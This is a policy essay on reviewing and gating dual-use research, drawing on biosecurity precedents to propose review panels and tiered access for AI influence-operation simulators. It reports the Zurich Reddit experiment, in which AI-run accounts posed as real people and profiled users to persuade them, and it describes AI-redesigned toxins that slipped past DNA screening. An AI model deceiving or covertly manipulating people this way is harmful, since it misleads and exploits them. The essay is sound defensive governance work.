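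The board also gave as reasons its judgment that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and new evidence it had heard that the details would help surveillance. Because the papers and the options changed at the same time, we can't tell from the vote which change mattered more. Michael Osterholm, a board member, later complained to NIH that the speakers at the March meeting had been one-sided.

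A team that plans to withhold a simulator's fitted settings is in much the same position as the editors in December 2011. If nobody has arranged how other scientists will get the settings, critics can reasonably call the plan suppression, and the team may give in and release them. Biologists have since built tiered access for some sensitive data, but such systems take time to set up. The board also reviewed the work very late. By then NIH had paid for the experiments, the groups had finished them, and Fouchier had talked about them in public, so little remained to decide except the wording of two papers.

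### When reviews happen now

American rules have since moved the review towards the start of a project. In March 2012 the government issued its first policy on dual-use research, which required its agencies to check the projects they funded against a list of 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy required universities to make similar checks. A wider policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and COGR, an association of research universities, expected it to "vastly" expand the number of agents and experiments that needed review.

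The policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. According to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the record of a workshop on publishing computer-based biology, the order rescinded the policy and allowed 120 days to replace it. In June NIH (2025) began ending or suspending support for projects that the order covered. The replacement was due in early September 2025 and came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

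The new policy, posted on the website of ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Such research has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily or evades a vaccine, and could cause serious harm to society. Research that only might produce such an outcome can still get federal money after a review.

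| When | Who reviews | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before a grant application | The lead scientist | Whether the project fits either definition, with a signed statement |
| Also before the application, if the project might fit | A committee at the scientist's institution: at least five experts in the life sciences, none with a conflict of interest | How the risks compare with the benefits, as a first estimate |
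| While an agency considers paying | One independent national board, with members from microbiology, medicine, cybersecurity, law enforcement, ethics and other fields | Whether the full assessment and the plan for preventing a dangerous result are good enough, within 90 days where practicable |
| At least once a year during the work | The institution's committee | Whether the scientist is following the plan and whether it still suits the risk |
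| As soon as the work may fit the prohibited definition | The lead scientist | Stops at once and tells the funder and the institution within 24 hours |
| At publication | The journal, if it has a procedure | Whether the paper needs stricter review than usual |

A scientist who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The national board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declared that their projects were not covered. The provision for journals, in the last row, is much weaker than the others because the government only suggests that they consider special procedures. The 2012 experiments would probably fall under the ban today, so the dispute would arise when the scientists applied for funding, before there was a paper to publish.

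As of December 2026, this system is incomplete. The agencies had until 18 October to set up the national board and until 17 November to publish guidance, but it is unclear whether they met either deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that projects flagged under the executive order stay paused until NIH's own requirements are in place.

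Scientists also disagree about the substance of the rules. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, a centre for infectious disease research, that the government should invest in safe facilities and training and not risk prohibiting work that helps to detect and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support.

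### How much of this fits influence research

For most of its history, the American system used a list of agents, and a scientist who worked with one of the 15 on it knew that the project needed further review. Influence research has no such list, and one based on topics would be useless, because almost any study of persuasion or recommender systems could help a campaign. The government has now replaced its own list with broad definitions, and complaints that they are vague suggest that influence researchers could have the same problem with a rule that covered "research that could aid manipulation". A short list of the parts of a release that need review would be easier to apply. It could include the parts already identified as hard for a campaign to get elsewhere (fitted settings, scored conversations and confirmed ranking signals), along with working code that runs accounts on a real platform.

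Funders also have less leverage over this research than over biology. Most academic work on dangerous germs needs expensive laboratories and public grants, but the influence simulators described earlier run on language models that anyone can download or rent, so a small company or a student could build another without outside funding. Even in biology the leverage is limited, since institutions that take no federal money are only strongly encouraged to follow the policy.

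The most important difference is that misusing biology research takes physical materials. Someone who reads a paper on bird flu still needs a virus, a laboratory and years of training, and companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers buy. The American policy reflects this by exempting purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Nearly all influence research is computational, and operators can use its results immediately once they have accounts and reach, which vendors sell.

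Some differences between the two fields favor influence research. One more simulator would do far less harm than a pandemic, and defenders have some chance to recover from it, so reviewers can approve more. They can also get better evidence. At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA, pointed out that nobody can build a suspect protein to see whether it would make a good weapon. A team with a persuasion tool can test it on volunteers who know what the study is about and give its reviewers a measure of how well it persuades.

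### What ethics boards miss

Researchers who study influence operations already go through some checks, but American ethics boards, as described earlier, do not consider whether the work could later be misused. Partnership on AI notes that these boards also usually review a project before it starts, not when the authors want to publish.

The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit shows how much this leaves out. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second AI model first guessed the other user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments,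 but the researchers did not tell members that AI was writing these ones.

An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study exceptionally challenging and gave non-binding advice to justify it better, inform participants as far as possible and respect the platform's rules. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study only after it had ended, and cited the committee's approval. When the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first considered it disproportionate to stop publication. The moderators told their members about the study in April 2025, which caused widespread anger. Reddit's chief lawyer announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

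Almost all the anger was about deception and consent, and it was justified. But no one involved was responsible for asking what a reader could do with the method, which automatically profiles strangers and tailors messages to each one. The combination of what was released and what was withheld was also close to the worst possible. A draft had already spread the claim that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as ordinary users' comments, which encourages anyone planning a campaign, but scientists cannot check whether the comparison was fair without the data.

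If the researchers had used paid volunteers who knew they might be talking to an AI, an ethics board would have had little to object to, but the method would have been just as useful to an influence campaign.

### What conference checklists miss

Conferences do ask about misuse. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist that appears with the paper. One question is whether they describe safeguards "for responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors answer yes, no or N/A, where N/A means the paper poses no such risk.

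Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) answered N/A in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They had groups of eight copies of one AI model discuss a public budget for 30 rounds, then tested whether the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had drifted. The answers drifted more than those of copies that received the same private briefing but never talked. Their code and data are public, and they justified the N/A by saying that the release contains experiment code and measurements of artificial agents, not model weights, scraped personal data or a high-risk generative model.

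That is a sensible answer for a study of statistical method, but the reason concerns the type of file, not what someone could do with it. Researchers who built a simulator for rehearsing covert campaigns could give the same reason almost word for word. The next table shows how they might use each of the three answers.

| Answer | What the authors might write (invented) | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
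| Yes | "We publish the code and send the fitted settings to researchers on request." | Which part they withhold, but not how they will judge a request |
| No | "Defenders need to run the campaigns unchanged, so we added no restrictions." | That they saw a risk and accepted it, for a reason others can dispute |
| N/A | "We release code and synthetic posts, not weights or personal data." | Nothing about campaigns |

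Authors who answer "no" are the most candid, but N/A looks better. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about a paper's limitations, and the same promise for this question would help. Another checklist item favours release. Reviewers may not reject a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark. A new simulator might well fall under this exception, so authors who withhold the code could face a greater risk of rejection than authors who tick N/A.

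NeurIPS has a separate question on wider impacts, and its guidance mentions disinformation and fake profiles as examples of harm. Zheng and colleagues used their answer to warn against treating simulated personalities as measurements of real people. That warning concerns honest users who trust the tool too much, rather than misuse.

Partnership on AI has tried to improve on this kind of self-assessment with six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. These include that authors disclose more about the possible consequences of their work, that leaders consider those consequences earlier and praise staff who spot them, and that conferences send risky papers through a separate review. It has also proposed a pool of experts who would advise on difficult cases under non-disclosure agreements, and who could include social scientists, security specialists,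 people from affected communities and science-fiction writers.

There is little evidence that anyone has taken this up. NeurIPS already required authors to discuss social impact before the recommendations came out, so its checklist can't count as a result of them. Nobody seems to have published a list of laboratories or conferences that adopted all six, and there is no sign that the expert pool ever started work. In the review of papers on AI cyberattack agents, far more papers acknowledged the dual-use problem than reported countermeasures, which suggests that researchers disclose risks more often than they act to reduce them.

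### Who could review influence tools instead

Conferences are the easiest place to start, because they already have reviewers and can reject a paper. They could replace the safeguards question with one about each part of the release, and send a paper to a few specialists if its release includes a part on the short list. But many authors post a draft and its code online before conference reviewers see them, and some never submit to a conference. Anthony Gitter, who develops biological AI models at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the National Academies workshop that many developers "don't care about publications" and simply put their models on a website.

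Funders can act before a project begins. In the Bio Funders Compact, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched in 2024, funders agree to include a safety and security review in their funding decisions. A foundation that supports influence research could do the same with three grant clauses: the team would show its design to an outside reviewer before building anything, the grant would pay for the review, and the team could withhold part of its work on the reviewer's advice without breaking a promise to publish everything. These clauses would not reach companies or unfunded students, but most academic simulators and audits come from universities that depend on grants.

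The hardest option is a standing panel that could advise any team that asked. German experience suggests that one panel should serve many institutions, because the country's many committees averaged roughly one case each in eight years, too few to learn much from practice. The panel might have seven members: a specialist in platform security, an election official or independent observer, someone from a group that influence campaigns often target, an investigator of real campaigns, a social scientist who studies persuasion, a computer security researcher and a lawyer.

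Some of these people have interests of their own. A platform employee might want to bury an audit, and an election official may answer to a party that runs influence campaigns itself. The panel should publish its members' names and bar anyone with a stake in a decision from voting on it. Given Osterholm's complaint, it also needs to hear from people who disagree with the authors. Members would sign non-disclosure agreements about the tool but could still publish a dissent in general terms.

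The panel then needs a rule for handling disagreement, and biology offers two contrasting cases. Twist Bioscience and Microsoft had outsiders read their report on the gaps in DNA-order screening before publishing it. Diggans recalled that the reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious had an outsized influence, because the authors tended to keep removing material until everyone was satisfied. EvolutionaryScale, which makes protein models, also consulted experts before a release. Nick Sofroniew of the company said it asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed without much trouble. The company chose the experts and wrote the questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but asking about specific uses is still good practice.

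To see what the voting rule does, suppose seven reviewers judge independently, and each has a 20% chance of objecting to a harmless part and a 50% chance of recognizing a dangerous one. These numbers are invented.

| Objections needed to hold a part back | Harmless parts held back | Dangerous parts held back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 99% |
| 2 | 42% | 94% |
| 3 | 15% | 77% |
| 4 (a majority) | 3% | 50% |

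If one reviewer's objection is enough to withhold a part, a release with nine harmless parts loses about seven of them. If withholding a part takes a majority, half of the dangerous parts get through. A single-reviewer veto makes sense when one mistake could start a pandemic. With influence tools, mistakes do less harm and withholding too much deprives defenders of useful tools, so requiring three objections from a panel of seven is a reasonable starting point. The panel could also let any one member delay a part for 30 days by describing who would misuse it and how, which would give that member time to persuade two others.

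The panel should review a project twice, first at the design stage and again when there is a draft. The first review should be short and take place before anyone has built the tool or recruited participants, because only then can the team easily change what it makes. In the 90-day timetable for a ranking weakness, the team would send the draft to the panel on day 60 and get an answer before day 90. To keep the queue short, projects without a listed part would need only the first review. Partnership on AI warns that researchers will avoid a review that is too cumbersome.

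All this costs money. At the workshop, Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said she doesn't expect academics or small start-ups to be able to afford managed access to biology tools without government funders. An influence panel would need funding too, and platforms are the obvious source, but taking their money would do the most harm to the panel's independence. Until a panel exists, a team can ask three or four people who fit the descriptions above to read the draft and write down their objections.

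### Questions for the reviewers

The reviewers can go through the questions below when the team has a design, and again when it has a draft.

| Question | Answer that should change the plan |
|---|---|
| What are the separable parts, and do any files contain more than one? | Prompts or real people's profiles sit inside the code: separate them before judging anything else |
| Who could use each part who couldn't manage without it? | The reviewers can name such a group: hold that part back or restrict it |
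| Did the result come from simulated agents, volunteers or a live platform? | Volunteers or a live platform: assume that it will work better for an attacker |
| Which defender has asked for this part, and what would they do with it? | None: the findings alone may be enough |
| Who can fix the weakness, and what did they reply? | Nobody has told them: report it privately first |
| What have the authors already disclosed in talks, drafts or earlier papers? | The sensitive part is already out: withholding it now protects little |
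| Can another scientist check the main claim without the withheld part? | No: let one outside scientist check it in confidence |
| Is there a working way for qualified people to get the withheld part? | No: build one before promising partial publication |
| Whose words, profiles or accounts are in the files, and did they agree? | They did not agree: remove the material or ask them |
| Which people would a campaign with this tool probably target, and has anyone from that group read the plan? | Nobody has: find a reader before going further |
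| Does the planned date fall in the 30 days before a vote? | Yes: move the date unless a campaign is already using the weakness |
| What does each reviewer gain or lose from publication? | Anything substantial: that reviewer can comment but not vote |
| What would show that the decision was wrong, and who will look for it? | Nobody will look: choose the narrower route |

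## Sharing only with vetted users: how to build the gate

If reviewers conclude that a part is too useful to withhold but too risky to publish, the developer needs a gate, meaning a procedure for deciding who may use the part and a system through which they use it. Nobody had built one when the bird flu papers came up for publication. Microsoft and its partners later built one for the Paraphrase Project, their study of AI-redesigned toxins that got past the screening of DNA orders. Their gate is the closest available model for influence research.

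### From a hidden flaw to a published paper

Software that screens DNA orders mostly compares them with known dangerous sequences. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign ricin, a potent poison. The new versions had unfamiliar sequences but similar predicted shapes, so some might still have been poisonous. Twist Bioscience and another DNA maker ran thousands of them through their screening software, and nearly all passed. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that a White House biosecurity official read their draft at a workshop and advised Horvitz not to distribute it.

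Horvitz's team handled the finding like a software flaw. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Jacob Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, explains in Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* how the team decided whom to tell. Anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours could hear about it, because "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them".

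On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said the first fix reached the major screening platforms within a week or two. A fix that worked for ricin might have failed on other proteins, so the team then tested 62 controlled toxins and 10 viral proteins. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* puts the total at roughly 76,000 variants.

Before the upgrades, the software recognised nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. One tool flagged about 23% of them, and detection of ricin variants sometimes fell to zero (Ticong 2025, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*). After the upgrades, the tools flagged 72% of all variants on average. Detection matters more for the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work, because a toxin that doesn't work is harmless. The upgraded tools caught 97% of those (Wittmann, Alexanian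 and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*).

Both figures rely on computer designs, since the team made none of the proteins. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) later reported laboratory tests with harmless stand-ins and concluded that current AI tools could not reliably redesign a protein to evade screening and still work. The flaw may therefore have been less dangerous than it first looked.

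The team told the DNA industry's main consortium about the flaw and the fix in July 2024, posted a preprint that December and published the paper in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Wittmann said it took a year and a half to nearly two years to work out what the paper should contain and how to release the rest. Other teams can avoid much of that delay by planning the gate while they build the tool.

### The scheme at IBBIS

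*Science* rejected the first version because it lacked the detail needed to reproduce the study, according to The Tech. Horvitz's team had left out the sensitive details on purpose, and the reviewers wanted some of them restored. The team then proposed that a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), hold the material and decide who could have it, and the journal agreed. Microsoft Research knows of no earlier case in which a leading journal formally accepted tiered access for handling hazardous information.

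An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved users sign an agreement suited to the material they will receive, in which they promise not to disclose it. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said on the Microsoft Research podcast that the team asked whether publishing each piece would change the risk, given what anyone could already do with open tools. The team sorted the pieces that would change the risk into three tiers.

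| What the user receives | How it might help an attacker |
|---|---|
| The redesigned sequences | Saves the work of setting up the design tools |
| The sequences and a record of which ones the software caught | Also shows which ones got through |
| The code | Provides a ready-made system for producing and testing more |

Alexanian said the committee assumes people should get access and looks for reasons to rule them out. Rejected applicants receive a list of those reasons and can reply. IBBIS can also declassify material once the risk has fallen, and the scheme provides for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment intended to pay for storing the files and reading requests in perpetuity.

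The size of the endowment, the number of requests and approvals, and the waiting times don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether applicants get what they need. There is better evidence that the gate helped the team publish. Alexanian pointed out that the 2025 paper contains a lot of information that the 2024 preprint left out. The team also used the gate again for a follow-up test of the patched software. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and refers readers to IBBIS for the data.

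The scheme has a weakness that a gate for influence research tools should avoid. Alexanian is a co-author of the *Science* paper, and Microsoft, which led the study, endowed the gate. A scientist who wants to challenge the study must therefore apply to an organisation with a stake in it. The committee may be fair, but a critic it refused would have reason to doubt that.

### Matching the checks to the risk

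The IBBIS scheme covers one study. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, covers biological AI tools in general. It sorts them into four risk levels and matches each level to checks on the user. The checks also depend on whether the user receives a copy of the tool or only sends requests to a copy on the host's computers.

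| Risk of the tool | Who may have a full copy | Who may use it on the host's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Such users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Such users with a specific project that requires it | Such users with a reason to need it |

To confirm that an applicant is identifiable and legitimate, the host checks an email address or phone number and an affiliation, or accepts a reasonable explanation of one. To confirm that the applicant has a reason to want access, it might also call them or look at identity papers, and check for publications or other links to the field. To confirm a specific project, it can ask for grant documents or speak to a colleague who knows the plan.

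Users of a hosted tool need less vetting than people who receive a copy, because the host can watch for unusual activity and keep the tool's safeguards in place. Someone with a copy can remove the safeguards and pass the tool on. Hosting can also widen access, since users need less technical skill and no powerful computers of their own.

Carter and Butchello suggest a higher risk level for a tool trained on new experimental data, because others can't easily get the same data. By the same reasoning, an influence simulator that runs on a language model's predictions about people could stay at a low risk level, while one calibrated on measurements of real audiences belongs at a higher level.

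A separate proposal would control the data rather than the finished tool. Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues set it out in *Science* in February 2026, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises it. The proposal would assign biological datasets to five levels, from 0 to 4, modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use. Most data would stay open, and the controls would focus on new data that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people or how well it evades immunity.

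The proposal assumes that AI models can't do much with dangerous viruses unless they have seen data about them, and there is some evidence for this. Two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral data out of training. But someone who has the data can restore some of the ability. When researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Controlling data therefore works only while the data are hard to find elsewhere. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also favours tiers but considers it unresolved how much biological data they would have to cover.

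In influence research, the closest equivalent is a set of conversations scored by how much each one changed a real person's views, like those the UK AI Security Institute mostly kept private. Ordinary chat logs and social media posts are plentiful but lack these scores, and restricting them would do little to stop someone from training a persuasive model.

### Which parts of an influence tool to gate

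A gate costs money and delays honest users, so it makes sense only for the parts of a release that influence campaigns would struggle to get elsewhere and that honest users need. Ordinary prompts should stay open because they are easy to get. Findings and methods should also stay open, since other scientists can't assess a study without them.

Some dangerous parts shouldn't be shared even with vetted users. An exploitable ranking signal that a platform hasn't fixed may fit in one sentence, which anyone can remember and pass on, so it belongs in a private report to the platforms. Researchers should also withhold code that runs accounts on a live platform, because other scientists can usually check a study on a simulated network.

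That leaves the settings fitted to real audiences, the scored conversations, and any model trained on those conversations. Critics need them to test a study's claims, and defenders can use them to try out countermeasures. The developer could divide the release as follows.

| Tier | Parts | Who can use them | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Findings, methods, ordinary prompts, summary tables, and simulator code with made-up settings | Anyone | Download |
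| Registered | The simulator with fitted settings, running only campaigns from a fixed menu | People whose identity and affiliation the host has checked | On the host's servers, with a limit on the number of runs |
| Project | The same simulator with campaigns of the user's own design, scored conversations, and models trained on them | A named team with a specific project | In a secure environment, where the host inspects results before they leave |
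| Closed | Code for live accounts, unfixed ranking signals, participants' identities | Nobody, through this gate | Platforms receive the signals privately |

The limit on runs matters because a user who could run the simulator thousands of times might work out the fitted settings from the results.

A secure environment is a remote computer on which users can analyse material but can't copy it out. SOMAR, an archive for social media research data at the University of Michigan, already requires approved teams to use its restricted datasets inside one.

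Refusing downloads may prevent more misuse than vetting applicants more strictly. In the invented simulator example, posting the code to forty firms that sell covert campaigns added 240 units of misuse. One of those firms might get through the gate by posing as a research group. If it can only use the simulator on the host's servers, its chance of having such a tool rises from 20% to 100%, which adds at most 0.8 × 20 = 16 units. If it can download the simulator and sell it to the other firms, the added misuse could climb back to about 240 units, fifteen times as much.

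This protection matters more in influence research than in biology. DNA orders can be screened, but a leaked influence tool faces no similar check before it is used, though a platform may later detect the campaign.

### Who runs it and how applications work

A university data archive is probably the best host, with a second archive named in advance in case the first one closes. The developer should not be the host because it may not welcome critics, and neither should a platform, which may want to bury an audit. A government host would also deter people. An expert Carter and Butchello interviewed said that some scientists might hesitate to identify themselves for fear of losing funding or being intimidated because of their research interests. That danger is obvious for people who study their own government's propaganda.

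Applicants would say who they are, who pays them, what they want to find out and why the open tier isn't enough. They would declare any work for political campaigns, public relations firms or governments. The host shouldn't rely on a website and a professional-looking profile, because influence operations routinely invent both. A video call and a conversation with a known colleague would be harder to fake, though a firm could still recruit a genuine academic.

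Checking people is fairly cheap. In *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), Acelas and colleagues tested screening on 41 customer profiles. Human screeners cost $14.04 per customer, or about 15 minutes' work at the assumed wage of $54 an hour. The cost fell to $1.18 when an AI model gathered the information and a person reviewed its report. The best model met the standard on 90% of the checks, compared with about 80% for the human screeners. Acelas and colleagues would still leave the final decision to a person.

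Suppose a host receives 200 registrations and 60 project applications a year, and three reviewers spend two hours each on every project. At $54 an hour, the reviews would cost 60 × 6 × $54 = $19,440. A full-time administrator, who also handles the registrations, would cost about $108,000, and the secure computers might cost $50,000. The total is about $177,000 a year, which would require an endowment of about $4.4 million paying out 4% a year. Only the wage comes from the experiment, and the other figures are guesses. Still, they suggest that one host should serve many tools, since the administrator and computers cost nearly as much for one tool as for ten.

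NIH's *FITBIR Data Access Request* (2026), for a US archive of brain injury data, says reviews generally take 15 to 20 working days. With that as a benchmark, a gate for influence research tools could promise a response within 20 working days for projects and five for registrations. Platform security teams and election observers can't wait that long during a live campaign, so the host should approve them in advance and give them access within a day.

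If the host refuses an application, it should give reasons, as IBBIS does. A member of the outside panel who took no part in the decision could hear an appeal within ten working days. An applicant who loses the appeal could still send in analysis code for the host to run, and receive the results after inspection. A critic could then test the study's main claim without seeing the restricted material.

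The developer and host should also agree on when to open the restricted parts. They could review the restrictions each year and release the fitted settings once those settings no longer match how people use the platform, or once someone else has published an equally good simulator. Scored conversations will probably need protection for longer, because people's beliefs and private details go out of date more slowly than a feed does.

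### Objections and replies

Even a well-designed gate can be slow. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that by May 2026, almost 50 applications had been filed for platforms' internal data under the EU's Digital Services Act, but no researcher had received access. An archive that already holds the material has fewer steps to complete, but it can still fall behind. Publishing its waiting times would at least make delays visible, and any application still undecided at the deadline should go straight to the panel member who hears appeals.

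Unequal access is harder to fix. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Simple rules can cause this bias unintentionally. The brain injury archive, for example, rejects every request from a public email address, such as a personal webmail account. In the DNA experiment, checks on email addresses went wrong more often for Chinese customers, largely because researchers in China more often use personal accounts.

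*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vet and vouch for their users of biological AI tools, with consequences for misuse or careless oversight. A similar system for influence-operation research tools would give universities a reason to be careful, but it would leave out exiled journalists, independent fact-checkers and small civic groups, who are often closest to a campaign. In some countries, universities also answer to the government that runs the campaigns.

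The host could accept two references from people it already knows in place of an institutional affiliation, charge nothing and use reviewers from several regions. Hosted access would also help, because one run of the 50-agent simulator described earlier needed about 50 hours of computing, which many researchers in poorer countries can't afford. These measures wouldn't remove the inequality, since people with good contacts will still find references more easily. The host should therefore report its approval rates by region and by type of applicant.

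Enforcement is weak after a leak. A non-disclosure agreement binds the person who signed it but not whoever finds the file online, and suing someone in another country is slow and expensive. The host can put small differences in each team's copy of the data to trace a leak, then ban the user and inform their employer, but these steps don't retrieve the material.

A gate can be worthwhile even if it sometimes leaks. In the simulator example, access for five platform security teams added 100 units of defence, and a full leak would add 240 units of misuse. The gate's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm as long as the chance of a full leak is below 100 ÷ 240, or about 42%. Each extra group of users raises that chance, so the host should ask how much a new group would help with defence or with checking the science.

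Some academics also doubt that their colleagues will bother with restricted releases. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* reports, from its author's experience on promotion committees, that most committees still wouldn't count a restricted release as a real contribution, although they have learned to value open software. Hosting also costs money after a grant ends. An endowed archive covers that cost, but restricted release will remain unattractive to young researchers until universities and funders give credit for it.

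Finally, controlling access gives the host power over the field. It could favour its friends, keep out critics of a well-known study or drop a project that annoys a donor. Its files would also show who is studying which government's propaganda, which a hostile state would like to know. The host should publish its criteria and anonymised refusals, and should not let donors or developers veto applicants. It should delete identity documents after checking them and keep its remaining records out of reach of any government its users study.

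## What platform research-access programmes show about vetting

Access controls on biological research tools are too new to show how a host behaves after several years. Social media companies have a longer record, having admitted and refused researchers, changed the terms and closed whole programmes since 2018. Since October 2025, EU law has also required the largest of them to open internal data to researchers vetted by a public authority. The case that critics of such access cite most often is older than any of these programmes.

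### Cambridge Analytica and the missing control

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed it, but Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect information about their users' friends. The company later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people. Kogan's company passed data to the firm behind Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Ted Cruz and Donald Trump.

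Kogan collected this data through an app that used an interface open to any developer, not through research access. When Facebook introduced a stricter review of apps in 2014, it rejected his request for wider permissions, but existing apps kept their old access for another year. Facebook separately gave him data for research, but it contained only national totals for 57 billion friendships and identified nobody.

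Facebook's rules banned developers from passing data on, but the company couldn't control a copy once it had left. After a newspaper reported the transfer in December 2015, Facebook asked for the data to be deleted and accepted written assurances without checking them. A university ethics panel refused in 2015 to let Kogan use the app's data for academic research, but the consultancy already had the data.

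There is little evidence that the data affected any election. Britain's data protection regulator, which seized Cambridge Analytica's computers, reported in 2020 that the consultancy used mostly standard commercial methods and that some of the consultancy's staff doubted how well they worked. Kogan told a parliamentary committee that the personality scores were poor at describing individuals. Experiments with consumer advertising have found more clicks and purchases when an advert matched a person's personality, but Facebook's software chose who saw each advert, so the groups were not strictly comparable. Nobody has published a controlled test of Cambridge Analytica's own adverts.

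The breach of privacy was serious whether or not it changed anyone's vote. It also led Facebook to sharply restrict its developer interfaces in 2018, and many academics lost the data they relied on.

### Twitter's archives, from public files to a closed consortium

In October 2018 Twitter published the posts of accounts it had removed for taking part in state-backed campaigns. The first release held more than 10 million tweets from 3,841 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency and 770 linked to Iran. Anyone could download the files, but Twitter used codes in place of names for accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, in case it had removed someone by mistake. Researchers who needed the real names had to sign an agreement. By the end of 2021 Twitter had published 37 datasets on campaigns from 17 countries, with more than 200 million tweets.

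The public files let people with no connection to Twitter build detectors and check one another's work. They also identified the Russian accounts, so researchers could study who had seen them. A team that included political scientists at New York University compared those accounts with the feeds of Americans who had answered surveys during the 2016 campaign. One per cent of these users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the team found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The archives contained only the campaigns that Twitter had caught and few details of how it had traced them. No campaign is known to have learned from the files, but one that had would have no reason to disclose it.

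Twitter then replaced public release with access for vetted researchers. It announced the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium in December 2021, planned to give members data on misinformation as well as state campaigns, and opened applications to researchers generally in September 2022. The earliest members included the Stanford Internet Observatory. In August 2022 Stanford and the analysis company Graphika used data from Twitter and Meta to describe a covert campaign that promoted pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia. Most of its posts got only a handful of likes or shares.

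Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, about a month after the consortium opened to general applicants. He cut most of the company's staff, and the consortium soon stopped receiving data. In 2023 the company ended free academic access to tweets. Researchers who had downloaded the public archives could keep using them, but consortium members had no right to datasets that Twitter had not yet shared.

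### CrowdTangle and the programmes that replaced it

Facebook bought CrowdTangle in 2016. Academics, journalists and election monitors used the tool to see how public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. One journalist used it to publish daily lists of the links that got the most engagement on Facebook, which right-wing commentators often dominated. Executives argued that the lists were misleading because engagement is not the same as views, and in 2021 the company broke up the CrowdTangle team. The company, by then renamed Meta, announced in March 2024 that it would close the tool, and shut it down on 14 August, less than three months before the US presidential election. More than a hundred organisations had asked it to wait until January.

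The Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, contains some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as view counts for posts. Applicants must work for an academic or other non-profit organisation and want the data for research in the public interest, which excludes most newsrooms. They apply through an archive at the University of Michigan, so Meta doesn't choose the researchers, though it decides what the library contains. Researchers analyse the data in a secure environment.

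TikTok itself reviews applications to use its research interface, which is open to academics and some non-profit researchers in the United States and Europe. It limits how much data they can collect each day, and its early terms also required them to send TikTok their papers before publication. Researchers must refresh their data regularly and delete anything that is no longer on the platform. The deletion rule protects users who change their minds about a post, but it is a poor rule for research on covert campaigns, because TikTok removes their posts when it catches them. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the interface as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

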